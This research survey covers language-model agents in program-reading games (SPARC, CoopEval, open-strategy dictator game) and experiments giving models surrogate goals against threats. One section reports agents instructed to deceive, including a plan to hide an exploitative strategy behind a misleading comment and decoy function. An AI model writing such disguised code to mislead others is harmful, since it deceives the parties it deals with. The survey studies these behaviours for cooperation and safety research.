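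In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player proposes to cooperate, accepts only if both have proposed it, and otherwise defects. This is an equilibrium, because a player who proposes to defect or declines gets at most 1 instead of 3. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always decline and then defect, since one willing player can't bind the other. Learning agents therefore still have to find the better equilibrium.

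The training method resembles LOLA in that an agent adjusting its proposals takes into account how they change the other agents' willingness to accept. For this it can use the others' actual policies or estimates of them. An additional constraint steers the agents towards proposals that everyone has an incentive to accept.

As an alternative, Haupt and colleagues (2022) had agents agree to formal contracts with binding transfers of reward. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a contract could make a lone defector transfer 3 to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 2 instead of 5, and cooperating against a defector would bring 3 instead of 0, so each player would do better to cooperate whatever the other did. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that changing the agents' rewards may not be feasible.

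In experiments on one-shot, repeated and longer sequential dilemmas, agents using the commitment method earned higher returns than agents using contracts with reward transfers. They also did better than agents that learned independently and agents that followed a mediator's recommendations, often because they had settled on commitments that benefited everyone. The environment enforced the accepted plans, so the agents never had to learn whether a promise would be kept.

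## Language models that write programs for each other to read

Neural networks can't usefully take each other's weights as input, partly because there are millions of them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that rearranging a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its behaviour. Two training runs can also produce networks that act alike but have very different weights. A network reading another's weights would have to recognise when different weights produce the same behaviour, and nobody has a workable method for this. Source code is far more compact, and language models have learned to read it.

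Until recently, having an opponent's source code wasn't much help. In 2013 members of the forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly. The next year's tournament gave programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents instead. A language model can read an unfamiliar program, judge what it will do, and write a reply, which neither tournament allowed for.

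### Predicting a program from its code

Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested these abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library of strategies. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them use random numbers. A model reads one program and answers yes or no to whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the right answers by running the programs.

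A model might recognise "TitForTat" by name without understanding the code, so each program also came in two disguises. The masked version has no comments and replaces the names of the strategies with meaningless ones. The obfuscated version also scrambles the names of functions and variables, leaving little but the logic. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
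| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The first two models reason at length by default, and the others were told to think step by step. Reasoning made a large difference to weaker models. Mistral Small scored only 40.2% on the original programs when it had to answer immediately. Programs with random numbers were harder for all models to predict.

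The small drop under obfuscation is good evidence that the models follow the logic. But the question is easier than the one a player faces in a program game. Always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. A program that always cooperates and one that plays tit for tat both count as "yes", although a player could safely exploit only the first. The programs in the benchmark also respond only to past moves, so the test doesn't show whether a model can predict a program that reads code.

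### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the second experiment, two agents, both running the open-weight model Kimi K2, wrote the programs over ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function, which played a ten-round game against the other agent's function. While writing, the agent could see the opponent's program from the previous meta-round and the full history. The function also received the opponent's current code as an input, so it could analyse that code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times.

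One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, so ten rounds of mutual cooperation gave each player 30 points and ten rounds of mutual defection gave each 10. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player pick up red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

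Each agent was given one of three instructions. Selfish agents were told only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped them, and were reminded that the opponent would see their code.

All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents, whom selfish and deceptive agents exploited moderately. Permission to deceive helped little, since deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on which types played each other.

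An older model, GPT-4o, classified how each program related to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often. Selfish agents mixed defence with exploitation. After the first meta-round, GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of strategies as unrelated to what the opponent had done. However, it also read each agent's private description of its plan, so it may have labelled some programs as feints because of intentions that the code did not carry out.

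In one published example, a deceptive agent in the Coin Game detected that its opponent always walked greedily towards the best coin. It planned a program that would try each of its own moves, predict the greedy reply, and choose the move with the best resulting score. To hide this, it also planned to include a misleading comment and a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule. The finished program looks one move ahead but contains neither the decoy nor the comment. The separate instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments.

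More importantly, the same program never reads the opponent's current code, because the model had copied the opponent's old rule into it. If the opponent changes its rule, the prediction fails. The ε-grounded FairBot, by contrast, runs whatever program the opponent has submitted.

This seems to be common. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how much each program used its opponent's code while running. Programs used it most in the first meta-round, when the model had no earlier program to study, and their use then dropped sharply. The agents still adapted, but the model did most of the reading between games, and the programs themselves relied on the history of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler with each meta-round and settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, which has no such familiar strategy, they grew more complex until near the end.

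### What "approximate program equilibrium" means here

In the third experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. They measured each type's average payoff against each other type, this time over 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and applied replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over the whole population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

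They call such stable points approximate program equilibria, but their test is much weaker than Tennenholtz's, which covers every program a player could submit instead. They compared each instruction only with the other two, using the average result of the programs each one produced.

Two tit-for-tat programs are not a program equilibrium, even if a population of agents that write them is stable. If both players submit tit for tat in a ten-round game, each gets 30. A player who instead submits a program that cooperates nine times and defects in the last round gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because no round remains in which to punish the defection. A program that read its opponent's code could detect the planned defection and respond in time, but the agents were moving away from programs that do this.

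### Improving one program against another

Lin and colleagues independently developed a more systematic way to write code in response to code, and released it in December 2025. They call it Programmatic Iterated Best Response. One player's program stays fixed while a language model, here o4-mini, improves the other's:

1. The model reads the fixed program and writes a reply.
2. A test run checks the reply for errors.
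3. The reply plays several games against the fixed program.
4. The error messages and a record of the games become written feedback, which a tool called TextGrad uses to revise the model's prompt.
5. After several such revisions, the players swap roles.

At the end, the procedure returns the pair of programs that achieved the highest total reward at any point.

The first tests were three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game is the most awkward of them. Each entry is the payoff to each player:

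| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If Column plays 2, Row's best reply is also 2, so players who only respond to each other can get stuck at 7. The programs immediately reached 11 each. They also found the best outcome immediately in a simpler coordination game, and within one update in a game that penalises certain matching choices. The model probably just identified the best outcome from the payoffs, since its prompt described the game.

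Level-Based Foraging was harder. Two agents on a grid must stand next to a piece of food and load it at the same moment, and they earn more by finishing quickly. In some games the agents came close to the best known total reward, about 0.554, but the average reward varied widely and fell in the later stages. The procedure returned the programs from step 16. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't yet stable.

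None of these tasks involves a conflict of interest, so they don't test whether reading code can make cooperation safe. Cooperation is possible in a program game because programs can read each other's code while playing. In this method, the model reads the opponent's code while writing a program, but the finished program does not read it during play. The loop would therefore lead to mutual defection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

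### Strategies in plain language

If a language model interprets the opponent's program, players can write their strategies in ordinary language, as they do in Glass. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and may either split them equally with a recipient or keep them all. Before deciding, the dictator sees the recipient's written strategy, which describes what the recipient would do as dictator. Each strategy plays both roles against all nine strategies, including itself.

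The payoff from v units is ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less the more a player already has. If the dictator keeps everything, the dictator's payoff is 4.11 and the recipient's is 0. If the dictator shares, each gets 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

The nine strategies, about 500 words in all, range from "I always SHARE" to rules about how the recipient treats third parties. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of documents and decided what the dictator's rule required. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated the exercise and agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The models did not choose strategies or play for themselves.

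The dictator shared in 55 of the 81 cases, or 68%. This doesn't measure how much readability raises cooperation, because Glass ran no tournament with hidden strategies, and the share depends on which nine strategies were in the pool. The effect on incentives is clearer. If the documents were hidden, changing one's own could not affect anybody else's decision, and always taking would earn the most. With readable documents, it came last:

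| Strategy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Mirror: share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition: share with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 59.0 |
| Chivalry: treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows them either to both share or to both take, as with any two promises to do what the other does. The adjudicating model chooses sharing. In a published example involving Mirror, the model reasoned that tit-for-tat strategies cooperate when they meet, so the symmetric case should end in sharing. Glass defends this as what the author probably intended, but recognises that it is a tendency of the adjudicator and doesn't follow from the strategy. If the two players used different adjudicators, both adjudicators would need to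 have this tendency.

Cooperation can also break down between strategies that both reward cooperators. The coalition takes from those who always share, because their sharing helps defectors survive. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from unconditional sharers, so it and the coalition take from each other. Glass simulated populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under strong selection, about 80% of random starting populations ended with the coalition, Mirror and a similar conditional strategy, and unconditional sharers nearly disappeared. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected the unconditional sharers.

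The payoff formula gives players a reason to cooperate. If payoffs were proportional to the number of units, two players who shared with each other would each get 30 + 30 = 60, and two who always took would each get 60 + 0 = 60. Sharing would bring no mutual gain, so players would have no reason to cooperate conditionally.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models choose for themselves in their benchmark, *CoopEval*. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games where individual and joint interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first.

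Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, or meet changing partners whose record they could see. They could hand their decision to a mediator with a published rule, or sign a contract that set payments depending on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after replicator dynamics had increased the share of the more successful models.

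| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, but the models' results ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. So a folk theorem for program games is a poor guide to how often language models would cooperate in them.

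The mediator is the closest of these mechanisms to a program game. A mediator that cooperates when both players delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone, has the same effect as two CliqueBots without comparing any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, the models' proposals made universal delegation an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The models can thus design a sound conditional rule when the setting requires one, but some still failed to use it. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often chose not to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable" even after working out which action was better.

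Glass suggests that one reason the models defect without a mechanism may be that they can't read each other's policies. That is possible, but the dictator game can't show it, because the models there applied rules that someone else had written. Tewolde and colleagues leave program games to future work.

### Tit for tat or program equilibrium?

When free to choose, the models in the coding experiment mostly wrote familiar reciprocal strategies. None of the programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe searches for a proof of cooperation or ends a chain of simulations at random. The models had little reason to write such programs, because ten rounds of play already let a program reward and punish past moves, and tit for tat is common in their training data. A proof-based program would also have had to include its own proof checker, since the models could not import software.

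Language models do better when the instructions specify a program design. In one experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, as a more robust version of CliqueBot. Two agents wrote their code separately and then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation.

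But the instructions already suggested much of the strategy, including searching the opponent's code for particular patterns, cooperating at first, and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played tit for tat would have cooperated every time. The programs also met only others written to the same instructions, so the result doesn't show whether they would have recognised a defector by its code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, pursues the same idea by giving language models signals of their similarity, and finds that these signals can induce cooperation.

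Newer models can work with the theory's harder constructions. Claude-based agents wrote most of the proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, but people had specified the programs and theorems. The proofs therefore show that models can reason about proof-based cooperation, but not that they would choose it.

The coding results also come from models that are old by the standards of the field. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Kimi K2 followed in July. The newest models in the mechanism benchmark date from late 2025, and the 2026 models in Glass's tournament only interpreted other people's strategies. Current models would probably score well above 88% on SPARC. It is harder to guess whether they would also write programs that read their opponents' code, because tit for tat works well enough in a repeated game without doing so. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would be a better test,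 because a program with no earlier moves to go on could cooperate safely only by reading its opponent's code. The test would be stronger if researchers also ran a version with the code hidden and compared the results.

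## Surrogate goals in language models

A language model can use a surrogate goal without reading or writing any code. It only has to respond to one kind of threat as it would to another. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published tests of several ways to get models to do this. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals, or on SPIs of any kind.

### Burning money instead of doing harm

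In these experiments, the surrogate goal is to stop a threatener from burning its own money. In one scenario, a restaurant owner named David has refused to pay for an entry in a dishonest company's business directory. In the original version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant unless he pays. The text states how much spreading the rumours would cost the company, and in the surrogate version the company threatens to burn that amount of its own money instead.

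An agent with the surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the first without the goal. If it would have paid 25% of the time to stop the rumours, it should pay 25% of the time to stop the burning. If it paid less often, the company would do better to threaten rumours, and the goal would not deflect the threat. If it paid more often, David would be easier to extort than before.

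DiGiovanni calls this sort of match "concession equivalence" and points out that an agent can have it without any broad change to its preferences, such as a general dislike of burnt money.

Oesterheld and colleagues needed models with sensible default behaviour before they could test for a match. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching trivial. Others, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers suspect this comes from the training data, where someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They therefore wrote a long standard prompt with instructions to maximise the user's expected utility, give in to highly effective threats, and ignore threats that wouldn't harm the user. All the results come from models that were given this prompt or trained on responses to it.

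### Four methods

The simplest method adds a prompt that explains surrogate goals and instructs the model to treat $1,000 of burnt money exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user. The prompt also includes short texts labelled as surrogate threats, ordinary threats or neither. It doesn't include sample decisions, because the right decision is probabilistic and depends on each model's default behaviour.

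This prompt conflicts with the standard one. One example of a threat to ignore in the standard prompt is an agent threatening to waste its resources on useless actions, which is very close to burning money. The added prompt includes a statement that it takes priority, but both prompts are still in the model's context.

The second method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Ideally, this would make the model as likely to give in to each surrogate threat as it originally was to give in to the matching ordinary threat. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only written examples, so the researchers paired each surrogate threat with responses to the ordinary one. In David's case, the model would read about burning money and learn to produce an answer about rumours. This worked surprisingly well, probably because the two threats are similar.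 The training data also included ordinary threats, to keep those responses unchanged, and pointless threats that the model should ignore.

The researchers tried responses from the original model and from GPT-4, a stronger model. The proportion of GPT-4's responses that gave in could differ from the original model's, so they discarded some responses to make the proportions match. For example, if the original model gave in 2 times out of 10 and GPT-4 gave in 5 times out of 10, they would discard GPT-4 responses that gave in until 2 remained for every 8 that refused.

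The third method divides the task into three steps:

1. **Detect.** The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. **Translate.** If it does, the model rewrites the text with the ordinary threat that the threatener would otherwise have made, at the same cost.
3. **Respond.** The model decides what to do about the translated text, or about the original text if it detected no surrogate threat.

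Each step takes place in a separate context, so the model sees only the text passed on from earlier steps, not its work on them. When it responds, it has no sign that anyone mentioned burning money or surrogate goals. If the first two steps are correct, the response must match the default, because the model is answering an ordinary threat.

A single chain of reasoning wouldn't guarantee this. The model might refuse because the threatened act can't really hurt the user. An explanation of surrogate goals might also lead it to answer in the style of a game theory text. These concerns are plausible, but the experiments didn't isolate them. Testing the same three steps within one context would show how much the separation matters.

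The fourth method uses the same three steps with a fine-tuned translator. The researchers made the translator by training GPT-3.5 on pairs of surrogate and ordinary threats from 71 scenarios, and kept 30 for testing.

### Measuring the match

GPT-4 wrote most of the text of the 101 threat scenarios. People reviewed all the scenarios twice and corrected most of them. Besides the original and surrogate threats, each scenario has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 decisions for each threat and sampled again when a model refused to answer.

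For a given scenario, let p be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the original threat, and q the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of

(q − p)²

over all scenarios. Squaring prevents a method from scoring well by giving in too often in some scenarios and too rarely in others.

The researchers couldn't observe p and q directly, and 20 samples give only a rough estimate of each. Suppose the unmodified model gives in 12 times out of 20 and the modified one 8 times. The observed frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, and their squared difference is 0.04. But some difference would usually appear by chance even if p and q were equal, so the estimate subtracts f(1 − f)/19 for each observed frequency f:

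0.04 − (0.6 × 0.4)/19 − (0.4 × 0.6)/19 ≈ 0.015.

This corresponds to a gap of about 12 percentage points instead of the observed 20. If both models had given in 10 times out of 20, the estimate would have been about −0.026. An estimate that is right on average has to be able to fall below zero, even though a true squared error can't be negative. An average error of 0.001 over all scenarios would mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

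A good method should also leave the model's other behavior unchanged. To check this, the researchers created 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, so the surrogate goal should not affect how an agent responds. In 950 scenarios the fire would be an accident, and in 266 someone plans to burn the money, for instance as performance art. The researchers also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness, and asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of various personalities.

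### Results

The single prompt produced a much worse match than the other methods on every model. The table summarises the main comparisons. For scenarios without threats, it shows roughly how much the probability of acting to save the money changed, on average, in models that reasoned before answering.

| | Single prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and original threats | poor | best | close second |
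| Responses to original threats | changed | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Giving in to pointless threats | varied by model | generally no increase | generally no increase |
| Change in scenarios without threats | just over 5 points | about 9 points | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Scores on standard tests | fell for some models | little or no change | little or no change |

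When models given the single prompt had to answer without reasoning first, their behaviour in scenarios without threats changed by more than 10 points, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider unacceptable for most purposes. The prompt's other side effects were hard to predict from a model's general ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4, which is similarly capable, did as well as before on these tests but refused far more often when asked about the personality statements.

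The three-step method had the fewest side effects because, when the detector finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and answers as usual, so only the detector's mistakes can change its behaviour. The researchers therefore favour this method overall, although fine-tuning matched the original responses slightly more closely.

That ranking is less certain than the advantage of both methods over the single prompt, because the results for fine-tuning and for a properly working three-step method come mostly from different models. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With the plain three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, which left valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The refusals probably came from its safety training, since translation requires a model to write a threat of real harm.

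GPT-3.5 also learned better from its own earlier responses than from GPT-4's, although developers often train weaker models on the output of stronger ones. The aim was to preserve a model's existing behaviour, and its own responses are the most natural examples of that behaviour.

The poor match under the single prompt also matters for the theory of SPIs, because Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Here the models responded differently to two threats even though the researchers had explicitly told them to treat the two as equivalent. Designers who use language models as delegates have to build in this consistency and test for it.

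### Where the scenarios were easier than real threats

The translator's task was easy because the scenarios usually named the ordinary threat in advance. David's scenario mentions the rumours, and their cost to the company, before anyone makes a threat. A real agent would have to work out which harm the threatener would otherwise have chosen. If it guessed too mild a harm, it would give in too rarely, and the threatener would have a reason to go back to the original threat.

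The agents also had only two options, to give in or not. With more options, it can be unclear what counts as responding to a surrogate threat in the same way as to a real one. A business owner threatened with hostile advertisements might pay for favourable ones, but there is no obvious equivalent when the surrogate threat is to burn money. Third parties cause a similar problem, because a real threat may draw them into the dispute while the surrogate threat leaves them unaffected.

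Nobody in the experiments played the threatener. The researchers wrote both threats, so the results don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to target it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This would also deal with the problem of extra options, since no one would have to decide which responses correspond.

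The three-step method might be easier to make credible than fine-tuning, which hides the surrogate goal in the model's weights. The code connecting the three steps is short, and an opponent who had read it could test the detector and translator without understanding how the model makes its final decision. But the opponent would still need assurance that this code was running and that nobody had altered the final step to refuse more often.

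A determined threatener might also try to manipulate the agent. The dataset includes versions in which the threatener speaks aggressively, hints at the threat, or argues that the target should care about burnt money, but the published results don't use any of them.

The models were old by the time the paper appeared. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before publication. Newer models would probably detect and translate threats more reliably. They may also follow the single prompt better, which would reduce the advantage of the more elaborate methods. Repeating the experiment on current models would be fairly easy, because the paper includes the main prompts and explains how to generate the scenarios.

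### Testing for hasty commitments

The experiments show that designers can give a model something close to a surrogate goal. Whether a model would think of using an SPI itself, or would rule one out by committing too soon, is a separate question. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda plans to test this by looking for several kinds of failure:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that could prevent an SPI later, including when the user asks for such a commitment.
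- It fails to suggest an SPI in a situation where one is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands what an SPI is even after reading a definition, or rejects one because of a clear mistake about the other side's incentives.
- It treats disputed questions about SPIs as settled.
- It makes a high-stakes commitment without first looking into alternatives, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The tests would start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually to richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The Center also wants to see whether simple measures help, such as giving the model reading material about SPIs.

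DiGiovanni wants to count only unambiguous failures. A model may have good reasons to refuse an SPI, and researchers disagree about when accepting one is rational. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that training a model to avoid every suspicious commitment might make it too slow to adopt commitments that support SPIs. According to the agenda, clear failures will probably appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unclear how much the behaviour of current models will reveal about later ones.

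The agenda links to a preliminary example of this work. By the summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk had also posted a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which behaviour counts as clearly bad. The code is in a private repository that collaborators can ask to join. This is so far a pilot study, and it doesn't establish how often models commit too hastily.

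The Center is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. The planned tasks include finding and repairing errors in theoretical claims, telling serious objections from superficial ones, and reproducing results that researchers haven't published. The Center plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because AI companies could use it as a training target and so improve their models' conceptual reasoning more generally.

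DiGiovanni's remark that current models are mostly poor at such reasoning was based on experience using them as research assistants, not on a benchmark. It dates from April 2026, and according to the agenda, the range of tasks models can help with may soon grow quickly. A model that reasons poorly about the theory may also still be able to use an SPI. In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision isn't told that surrogate goals exist.

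### What developers have done

No AI developer has publicly reported giving its models surrogate goals or any other SPI, though OpenAI provided credits for the experiments and Anthropic gave free research access to its models.

The Center held a workshop in February 2026 on what AI companies could do to make SPIs more likely. Outside participants stressed that the concepts needed more clarification and that tests should look for plainly bad behaviour. Both points went into the April agenda.

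As part of the agenda, the Center also plans to write a case for keeping SPIs possible where this takes little effort, for example by including good material about SPIs in training data. The intended readers are technical staff at AI companies who make decisions about training and deployment. The Center considers this less controversial than asking companies to make SPIs a priority, but recognises that even if nobody rules out an SPI, it could still come too late to prevent a conflict.

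The written case would draw on historical precedents, such as single combat between champions in place of a battle. Another is counting coup, in which a Native American warrior of the Great Plains could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. The Center also plans to discuss where these comparisons fail. For instance, a language model's owner can't rely on a shared warrior culture to make the other side respect the result.

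Few people are working on this. The summer update describes very limited capacity as the main obstacle to progress, and only one of the Center's eight summer fellows was working on SPIs. In response, the Center planned a four-week online course for August 2026 to train more researchers, and it hoped to hire some of them.
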